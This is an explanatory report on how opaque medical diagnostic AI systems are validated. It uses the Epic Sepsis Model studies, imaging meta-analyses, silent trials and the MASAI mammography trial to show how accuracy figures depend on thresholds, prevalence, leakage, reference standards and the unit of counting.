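# Validating opaque AI diagnostic systems before and after deployment, and the role of interpretability and audit

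## What an opaque diagnostic system is and how its accuracy is measured

A diagnostic AI system is software that takes information about a patient, such as a scan, a set of blood results or a written history, and returns a finding, a risk or a suggested diagnosis. Programmers usually build it by fitting a model to large numbers of past cases rather than writing rules by hand, and the model stores what it has learned as numbers. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that users can see the outputs but cannot follow the reasoning behind them, because the model is too complex, its maker keeps it secret, or both. A hospital that cannot check the reasoning has to judge the system by its results, so it matters how people measure those results and what the usual figures leave out.

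### Three kinds of system

Most authorised systems analyse images. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay for sale in the United States. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the software detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and marks where they are. It is built on a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to a narrower job.

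Other systems compute a risk score from patient records. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released the model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. Version 2 gives every adult in the emergency department or on a ward a score between 0 and 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025. The study was the first large test of this version at several outside health systems.

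Language models produce text. A doctor can describe a case to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and get back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. No such system had FDA authorisation by September 2026. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) found no device on the agency's list that uses generative AI or a large language model. Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts the text of the radiology report, has a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale.

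The FDA's list held 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026. Mesko counts 1,230 of them, or 76%, in radiology and 154 in cardiology, the next largest group. The latest decision on the list dates from 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), so Chest XRay is not yet included. The list is also incomplete because the FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, as it explains on the list's own page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA also treats only a subset of health-care AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The total is therefore a count of products with permission to be sold, and a poor guide to how much diagnostic AI hospitals use.

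### Where the opacity comes from

Trade secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. The first Epic model was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input (age, a lab value, a drug order) by a fixed weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. Disclosing the model would have removed nearly all of its opacity, because anyone with the weights could work out on paper what had raised a patient's score. Hospitals could not do this because Epic kept the model proprietary.

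Complexity is harder to remove than secrecy. If Epic published version 2, most of the difficulty of understanding it would remain, because it uses gradient-boosted trees. The fitting procedure builds a small decision tree, then keeps adding trees to correct the remaining errors, often for hundreds of rounds, and the score combines them all. A person can read any one tree, but nobody can follow the whole collection well enough to say why a particular patient scored 41. An image network, with its millions of weights, is even harder to understand.

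Disclosure would still help specialists. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) observes that nearly all research methods for estimating how confident a radiology model should be need its training data, weights or intermediate outputs, and that makers typically sell commercial products as closed boxes. The regulator can also know a fair amount that the buyer does not, because the FDA's public summaries omit most of what a maker may submit in an application.

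A reader's lack of training is a different obstacle. A nurse who has never studied statistics will learn little from a table of regression weights, even if Epic publishes it. Training would help, as would a colleague who can explain the table.

The later of the two Epic models is harder to follow than the earlier one, and more accurate on every measure that Wong and colleagues report. The added complexity may not be the reason, because Epic also addressed known faults in the method and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. How much each change contributed cannot be determined from the study.

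### Marking the answers right or wrong

Testers measure a system's accuracy by comparing its output with a reference standard, the test or judgement that they take as the truth, such as a biopsy or the agreed reading of several radiologists. Wong and colleagues used a set of criteria called Sepsis-3, which a computer can apply to hospital records. A patient counts as septic if doctors suspected an infection and a standard score of organ failure worsened by two points or more around the same time. Doctors count as having suspected an infection if they ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, within set time limits.

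The rule let the researchers label 227,091 hospital visits without having a physician review each one. They acknowledge that it labels a patient as not septic if nobody recognised the sepsis and the patient got neither cultures nor antibiotics. If the model also missed that patient, the study counts its error as a correct answer.

Once the labels exist, evaluators measure accuracy mainly with three proportions. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the system flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is what a doctor looking at an alert cares about.

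A system that produces a score also needs an alert threshold, the score at which it notifies someone. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Wong and colleagues looked for the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity in each of four health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Georgia. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would have caught less than the 60% of cases it expected, and the system would not have shown the shortfall.

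The 60% figure does not cover all sepsis cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that window. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. At that threshold, the model therefore flagged in advance 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare models without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose three diseased patients score 80, 55 and 30, and four healthy ones score 60, 40, 20 and 10. The patient at 80 outranks all four healthy patients, the one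 at 55 outranks three, and the one at 30 outranks two. The model therefore ranks nine of the twelve possible pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The AUROC is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

Version 2 of the Epic model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across the four health systems, while version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own studies of version 1 had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies and found 0.65. At 0.65, the model ranks a patient without sepsis above a septic one about one time in three.

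AUROC does not measure how a system performs at the particular threshold a hospital has chosen. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, therefore calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at working thresholds. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on admitted patients in which version 1 of the Epic model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at standard thresholds. A system can also achieve a high AUROC by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

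A model can also rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks do not match how often the disease occurs. Among patients given a 20% risk by a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 have the disease. If all of that model's probabilities were halved, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change, but every predicted risk would be too low by a factor of two. This matters whenever a doctor reads the output as a probability or a hospital sets its threshold as a probability.

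### Why the same accuracy gives different alerts

A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity could be used on 1,000 patients in a screening clinic, where 1% are ill, and on 1,000 in a specialist ward, where 20% are.

| | 1% ill | 20% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 10 | 200 |
| Ill patients the system flags | 9 | 180 |
| Healthy patients | 990 | 800 |
| Healthy patients the system flags | 99 | 80 |
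| All flagged patients | 108 | 260 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/108 = 8% | 180/260 = 69% |

Nothing about the software differs between the columns. In the clinic the healthy outnumber the ill by 99 to 1, and a tenth of a very large group swamps nine tenths of a very small one. In general, writing *p* for the share of patients who are ill:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

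The sepsis data show the same effect. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four systems (0.92) and the best specificity (96%), while Oregon had 0.85 and 88%. Yet an alert in Oregon was more likely to be correct, with a positive predictive value of 26% against MetroHealth's 20%, because 6.4% of the Oregon visits in the analysis involved sepsis and only 1.8% of MetroHealth's did. With Oregon's 6.4% and MetroHealth's specificity, the formula gives a positive predictive value of about half.

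Sensitivity and specificity often differ between hospitals, although the last calculation, like most textbook examples, assumes they stay the same. With sensitivity held at 60%, specificity ranged from 83% to 96% across the four hospital systems. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model does better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on those that develop during a complicated stay. The two hospital systems with the weaker results were the ones that contributed only specialist referral centres.

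The unit of counting can change the figures more than any of this. A model that rescores patients every 15 minutes produces dozens of predictions per visit, and a tester may evaluate the visit as a whole or each prediction separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers use the patient as the unit. At Emory, one in four of the visits that the model flagged involved sepsis. When each prediction was evaluated separately, and a positive prediction counted as correct only if sepsis began within four hours, about one in 24 positive predictions was correct. Both figures are accurate for the same model and patients, so a vendor could honestly report either.

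### What "does it work?" can mean

People who ask whether a diagnostic system works may be asking any of three questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

Validation may mean checking that the software computes what it should. It should read the scan file correctly, attach the result to the right patient and run the model its makers intended. Engineers test this much as they test other software, and regulators call it analytical validation.

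Or they may be asking whether the output matches the disease, which is what sensitivity, AUROC and the other measures above all address. Software can run exactly as its makers built it and still be wrong about patients. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that perform poorly on rare disorders or on a population unlike the one in their training data, and argues that such failures do not fit the category of "malfunction" in the FDA's incident reports.

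Patients presumably want to know whether they fare better when their doctors have the system. An accurate alert doesn't help if the doctor has already started treatment, so Wong and colleagues also tested the system with an earlier endpoint, the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. Version 2 still performed fairly well. Its AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.90, and its correct predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first sign, depending on the hospital. But this lead time helps only if staff act on the alerts, and they would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis due within 12 hours. The study was not designed to measure deaths or other outcomes, so whether version 2 saves lives remains unknown.

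Few AI medical devices have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study that looked at outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search would miss trials that appear in other registries or do not name the product, so the true number is probably somewhat higher than three, but it would have to be more than 40 times as high to reach a tenth of the devices. Most makers had little reason to run such a trial, because nearly all of these products reach the market by a route that does not require a new one.

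## Testing on stored cases

A maker that runs no trial can still test its system on stored cases, meaning the scans or records of past patients whose diagnosis the hospital already knows. This retrospective test is cheap and puts nobody at risk. The strength of a good result as evidence depends on where the cases came from, who decided which patients had the disease, and how many patients had it.

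### From the same hospital to several countries

The weakest design tests the model on patients held out from the dataset used to build it. Developers might fit the model to a random 80% of the patients and test it on the other 20%. In cross-validation they repeat this with a different part held out each time, until every patient has been in the test set once. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, calls this internal validation. It reveals overfitting, where a model has fitted quirks of its training patients and does worse on anyone else, but not a fault that both parts of the data share. For example, if a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine mainly for the sickest patients, and the model relies on the look of that machine's images, this shortcut will work as well in the test as in training.

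Testing on patients from a later period is somewhat harder, because equipment, record-keeping and the patients themselves may have changed. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They trained version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023, then evaluated its scores, which were hidden from staff, during 198,494 visits in the spring and summer of 2024. The AUROC was 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported from the three health systems where it developed the model. But each hospital group that trains the model locally gets its own copy, so the result is good evidence about Mass General Brigham's copy and weaker evidence about any other.

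External validation tests whether a finished model's performance holds up at a hospital other than the one where it was developed. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled 14 studies with internal test sets and 16 with external ones. Sensitivity was 94% internally and 85% externally, so the systems missed 6 in 100 fracture patients in internal tests and 15 in 100 in external tests. Specificity hardly differed. For early stomach cancer, *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* found an AUROC of 0.97 internally and 0.89 externally, but the external figure came from only four studies, and there were signs that weaker results had gone unpublished. Both reviews mostly compare internal results from some studies with external results from others, so part of each gap may come from differences between the systems tested.

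Models do not always do worse on outside patients. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a model for this eye cancer went from 0.864 to 0.931 on outside patients, possibly because the two groups of patients differed. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review in which most models did worse on outside data, but only about a quarter of the studies reported a loss of more than 0.10. The average can also mislead. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, pooled sensitivity was 92% in studies with internal tests only and 90% in those with external tests. But for the external studies, the prediction interval, the range in which the true sensitivity in a new setting would probably fall, ran from 32% to 99%.

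To see that spread directly, researchers need data from several places, preferably in several countries. They can train the model on data from all the places but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat with a different place left out. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* describes a model of movement and handwriting that was tested this way on Czech, Hungarian, American and Colombian data. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A brain-scan model in the same review scored 96% on its own data and 98% at a hospital in Jammu, India.

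Good results in four countries don't show that a system will work in a fifth, or that it will keep working in a hospital that changes its scanners. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer the word "evaluation". Tests on stored cases also cannot show what doctors will do with the system's answers.

### Leakage

All of these designs assume that the test patients are new to the model. That assumption fails when information from the test cases reaches the training, which is called leakage. The most common cause is probably patients with more than one image. Suppose 1,000 patients have three X-rays each and a developer sends a random 20% of the 3,000 images to the test set. For a given test image, the chance that both of the patient's other images are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. For the other 96% of test images, the training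 set includes at least one image of the same patient, so the model can score well by recognising the patient from a pacemaker or an old rib fracture. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set prevents this.

Collins and colleagues say that no participant should appear in both the training data and the test data. They also say that developers should not use the test data to adjust a model's settings or choose among candidates. If a team tries 50 versions on the test set and publishes the best one, that version's score is partly due to luck.

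Published studies sometimes break these rules openly. One study included in *Diagnostic performance of ultrasound characteristics-based artificial intelligence models for thyroid nodules* used the same data set for internal and external validation. In other cases, readers cannot tell whether the rules were followed. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reports that its test cases, from 2015 to 2020, were separate in time from its training data, which ran through 2019. These periods mostly overlap, so the dates alone don't rule out shared patients.

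A subtler kind of leakage comes through the inputs. The Epic model uses medication and procedure records, and a doctor who suspects sepsis adds to both, so a high score may reflect what the doctor already suspects. Dutta and colleagues checked for this by discarding every score that came after a given clinical action. When they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC for sepsis under the Sepsis-3 criteria did not fall. When they used the first order for lactate as the cutoff instead, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Lactate is a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. They conclude that the model did not get significantly worse before clinicians recognised the sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. Discarding scores also changes the mix of patients, which may account for some of the drop.

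### Test patients who are easier or sicker

Spectrum bias arises when the test patients are easier or harder to diagnose than the patients the system will be used on. Suppose a system finds 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones. On a test set of 80 large tumours and 20 small ones, its sensitivity is 88%. In a screening clinic where only 30% of tumours are large, its sensitivity is about 70%.

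The choice of patients without the disease matters as much. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, the first 100 heart scans came from 50 patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve and 50 controls. The two groups are harder to tell apart if more of the controls have a moderately narrowed valve.

In the sepsis results from Mass General Brigham, the model's AUROC depended on the mix of patients. In 68% of visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and sepsis was very rare among them. Including these visits makes ranking easier, because the model only has to score a patient with pneumonia above one with a sprained ankle. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the analysis was limited to patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department, who had most of the sepsis. For individual predictions of sepsis within eight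 hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute the decline to the narrower range of risk in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings. A hospital considering the model for its wards should therefore ask for the AUROC measured on wards.

### Who counts as having the disease

*Transforming sepsis management* notes that sepsis has no single gold standard, so every tester has to choose a definition. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three definitions. The first was Sepsis-3, which Wong and colleagues also used and which the Mass General Brigham team had used to train its copy. The second was SEP-1, the basis of US hospital quality reporting, which requires organ dysfunction and at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse. The third was the Adult Sepsis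 Event, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for counting cases and which requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

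The last two rows use thresholds that balance sensitivity against false alarms. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC and the longest warning, possibly because it relies on vital signs and blood results that the model also uses as inputs. Sepsis-3 gives the best positive predictive value, partly because more patients count as septic under it. The warning time differs partly because each definition uses a different event to mark the onset of sepsis.

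Comparing figures from different papers is risky because the results depend on how sepsis is defined. For version 1 of the model, Dutta and colleagues cite one study that found an AUROC of 0.63 with a definition based on SEP-1, and another that found 0.83 with one based on diagnosis codes. The hospitals also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the definitions.

Imaging studies also rely on imperfect standards of truth. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found one study that used a single senior reader's opinion and twelve that used a group's consensus, while others relied on tissue samples or the diagnosis made at the time. If the standard is a consensus of radiologists, a tumour they all miss counts as healthy tissue, and a system that finds it is given a false positive. Tissue samples avoid this, but doctors take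 them mostly from patients who already look suspicious, so a test that relies on them leaves out many cancers that nobody suspected.

### Scoring per patient or per prediction

As at Emory, the unit of counting had a large effect at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results for version 2 on the same 31,951 stays there, counted both per patient and per prediction. Counting per patient gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Counting per prediction lowered the AUROC to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

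The per-patient method favours the model. For a patient who develops sepsis, it keeps the highest score from the eight hours before onset and discards everything earlier, including any false alarms. For a patient who does not, it keeps the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays had a median length of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the software had little time to raise a false alarm. The method also uses the time of onset to decide which scores count, which a doctor treating the patient could not know in advance.

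Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one fires. When the Tufts team simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction dropped to 0.53, barely above chance. According to the team, this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then mutes the correct one.

The figure of 0.62 is probably pessimistic. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 per prediction, also looking eight hours ahead, but their model was trained on local patients, whereas Tufts used the general version. The Tufts team also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them. Since most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival, pooling all hours gives a model a higher AUROC for ranking new arrivals above patients who have been stable for days. Averaging by hour removes that advantage. Per-prediction figures therefore also depend on how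 they are calculated, and comparing two of them requires knowing the time window.

### Reader studies

The tests above measure the software alone, but a radiologist usually makes the final decision. In a reader study, several clinicians read the same cases with and without the system, and the researchers compare each reader's two sets of answers. Differences in skill between readers largely cancel out. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* used nine readers, from trainees to senior specialists, and two sets of brain scans. In each session, the readers saw the AI's marks on one set but not the other. The sessions were at least four weeks apart so that the readers would forget the cases.

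In the review of cancer imaging, this gap ranged from one week to six months, but four studies had none. In those studies, readers gave an answer, saw the AI's output and could then change their minds. In this design, the assisted reading is always a second look at the case, so part of any improvement may come from looking twice.

If nine readers each read the same 100 scans, the study has 900 readings but only 100 patients. The readings are not independent, because several readers will misread the same difficult scan. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which pooled reader studies of lung nodules, warns that its confidence intervals are probably too narrow because none of the studies published the data needed to correct for this dependence.

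Laboratory studies also usually include a higher proportion of cancers than screening does, because researchers would otherwise have to pay radiologists to read thousands of normal scans. The breast ultrasound study used 129 malignant and 129 benign cases. If half the cases were malignant, the system in the earlier screening-clinic example would have a positive predictive value of 90% instead of 8%. Readers may also be more alert when they expect cancer in every other case. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* acknowledges these differences but argues that comparisons between ways of working remain valid even if the absolute rates do not. That seems right only if AI helps alert readers as much as tired ones near the end of a long list.

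Readers in these studies often get less information than they would at work. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, seven radiologists saw no clinical details or earlier images. Most of the earlier research cited in *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* found that having older mammograms reduces false positives without changing the number of cancers detected. A reader without them will call back more healthy women than usual, so the AI may get credit for preventing errors that the older images would have prevented. Testing on patients as they receive care, including in randomised trials, avoids most of these distortions.

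### How many diseased cases a subgroup has

A test with tens of thousands of patients can still say very little about some of them, because only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity. If a system flags a share *s* of *n* diseased patients, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

The Tufts study gives the number of septic stays in each group, from which the intervals follow:

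| Group | Stays | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 31,951 | 1,049 | 62.0% | 59–65% |
| White patients | 20,029 | 775 | 63.1% | 60–66% |
| Black patients | 4,015 | 77 | 59.7% | 49–71% |
| Patients under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35.2% | 22–48% |

For patients under 34, even 54 cases are enough to show that the model misses a larger share of sepsis cases than it does overall at this threshold, because the whole interval for sensitivity lies below 50%. The comparison by race is much less certain. The Tufts study reports similar performance across racial groups, but its data are compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from almost 15 points lower to 8 points higher in Black patients than in white patients. Measuring a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 points requires about 370 patients with the disease. At the rate of sepsis among Black patients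 at Tufts, that means about 19,000 stays, or roughly a year of data, and the study had only eleven weeks.

The formula can give impossible limits when there are very few cases. Mass General Brigham had 10 SEP-1 cases among patients recorded as multiracial or of another race. If the model had caught eight of them, the formula would put the upper limit at 105%. Wilson's method, which handles small samples better, would give 49% to 94%. One group in the same study, women admitted through obstetrics, had a single case under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, and the published AUROC is 0.04 with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. The interval is narrow because the researchers estimated it by repeatedly redrawing patients from a sample with only one septic patient. It doesn't measure how well the model would rank another woman with sepsis.

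Reporting guidelines cover most of what a reader needs to spot these problems. The 27 items of TRIPOD+AI include a justification of the sample size, the differences between training and test data, and results with confidence intervals for key subgroups. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added or changed 18 items in an older guideline for diagnostic tests. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers the reasons for choosing the reference standard, how severe the disease was, what the patients without it had instead, and whether the mix matches the intended users' patients. Compliance with these guidelines is poor. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) checked 522 abstracts on AI in orthopaedics and found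 confidence intervals in 18.7% of those from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI and 16.6% from the 18 months after. Full papers may do better than abstracts, but *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) found that machine-learning studies met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average and that none of the studies reviewed fully reported a sample-size calculation, though these studies predate the guideline. Compliance also varies by field. It averaged 60% in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies of cancer patients. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, which covers 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, an AUROC or its equivalent was available for 64 studies, but only 38 reported calibration.

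## Testing on live patients before full use

Once a system has done well on stored cases, and before any doctor relies on it, a hospital can let it score patients as they arrive without showing its answers to the people treating them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call this a silent trial and note that others call it a shadow trial or silent evaluation.

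### What a silent run records

The hospital connects the system to the data feeds it would use in practice, such as the scanner archive or laboratory records, and fixes the software version and alert threshold. The system then scores every eligible patient at the moment a doctor would have received the score. The hospital records each score, its time and any case the software could not process, while staff treat patients as usual. Researchers later check which answers were right. At Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, a model predicted at admission how long each heart patient would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes six months of silent running there in 2024, covering 1,052 admissions.

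How long a silent run should last depends on what the hospital wants to learn. A broken data feed may show up within days, but measuring sensitivity requires a run long enough to include enough patients with the disease. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites that lasted about eight weeks. The study covered 9,266 women, and screening found cancer in only 73 of them. With 73 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 97%.

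### Faults that appear only on live data

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that a team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children built to predict from ultrasound images which children with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on images held out from the original data, but only 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent run from August to December 2020. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney in that run.

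The team first suspected that the drop in performance came from differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. Most of the drop came from the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs first raised the AUROC to 0.85, but the threshold still did not suit the new patients. Specificity was 32%, compared with 69% in the original test, so about two in three kidneys without a blockage would have triggered a warning. After retraining on both sets of data, the model reached an AUROC of 0.91 and a specificity of 54% in a second silent run.

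Kelly and colleagues also had trouble with thresholds, which they had set using images from around 2016. The silent run began in late 2023. After two weeks, the AI was recommending that 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other be recalled for more tests, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team wanted the AI's rate to be within two percentage points of the reader's, so it raised the thresholds. The AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, against 4.7% for the human reader at both services, so the second service still missed the target. The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so a hospital monitoring only that figure would not have noticed the problem. A newer scanner model probably contributed. In the older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on that model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

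Silent running also shows how many alerts staff would receive. Figures from Wong and colleagues imply that version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, at the threshold that catches 60% of cases, flagged about 51 patients a day at the University of Michigan, about 44 of whom did not develop sepsis. The model was already live there, but a silent run would have given the hospital the same estimate before any nurse had to respond to an alert.

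Hiding the scores also keeps them from influencing the reference standard. The Toronto team counted a kidney as blocked if the child eventually had surgery. A surgeon who had seen a high score might have operated because of it, and the score would then have counted as correct. Live sepsis alerts carry the same risk, because they can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic under Sepsis-3.

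A silent run cannot show any effect on care, since nobody acts on the hidden scores. It also cannot show whether doctors would follow a wrong answer or ignore a right one. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns against treating a study as evidence of benefit merely because it was prospective. The study also counts a flag as a false alarm if it marks a cancer that both radiologists missed, as do tests that take radiologists' consensus as the truth. In the older images, for which Kelly and colleagues had 39 months of follow-up, the system had flagged 25% of the cancers that were found between screening rounds.

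### Randomised trials

To measure how a diagnostic system affects patients, researchers have to compare patients treated with it to similar patients treated without it. In a randomised trial, they assign patients to the two groups at random, so any differences between the groups in age, illness or unrecorded factors are due to chance.

Researchers can randomise individual patients, which works well for mammograms because reading one woman's images with AI has little effect on how a radiologist reads the next woman's. It works less well for sepsis alerts, because a nurse who learns from the alerts to spot sepsis sooner will also give better care to patients in the comparison group, and the trial will underestimate the benefit. Researchers can avoid this by randomising wards or hospitals, or by switching hospitals to the new system in random order. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026)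 describes a trial in stroke care that switched hospitals in this way. But patients in the same hospital resemble each other, so randomising groups requires more patients than randomising individuals for the same precision.

Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure. Accuracy is quick to measure, while deaths and disability take longer and usually require far more patients. Accuracy can improve without reducing either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, software that marks growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in growths smaller than 10 mm, few of which would have become dangerous soon. The trial did not measure how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer, so the size of any benefit on those outcomes is unknown.

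With sepsis, the problem more often arises after the alert. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* points out that studies are inconsistent about who receives the alert and what that person should do. An early, correct warning does not help the patient if it goes to a nurse who cannot order antibiotics or reach a doctor to order them.

### The MASAI trial

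Researchers have begun trials of language models, including one in Kenya, but the studies in breast screening are much larger. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's images, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave the images a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read images with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

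Reading workload fell by 44%, from 200 readings per 100 women to about 112. The danger was that a single reader would miss cancers that a second reader would have caught. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez reports.

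| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal because the upper limit was just below 1.20.

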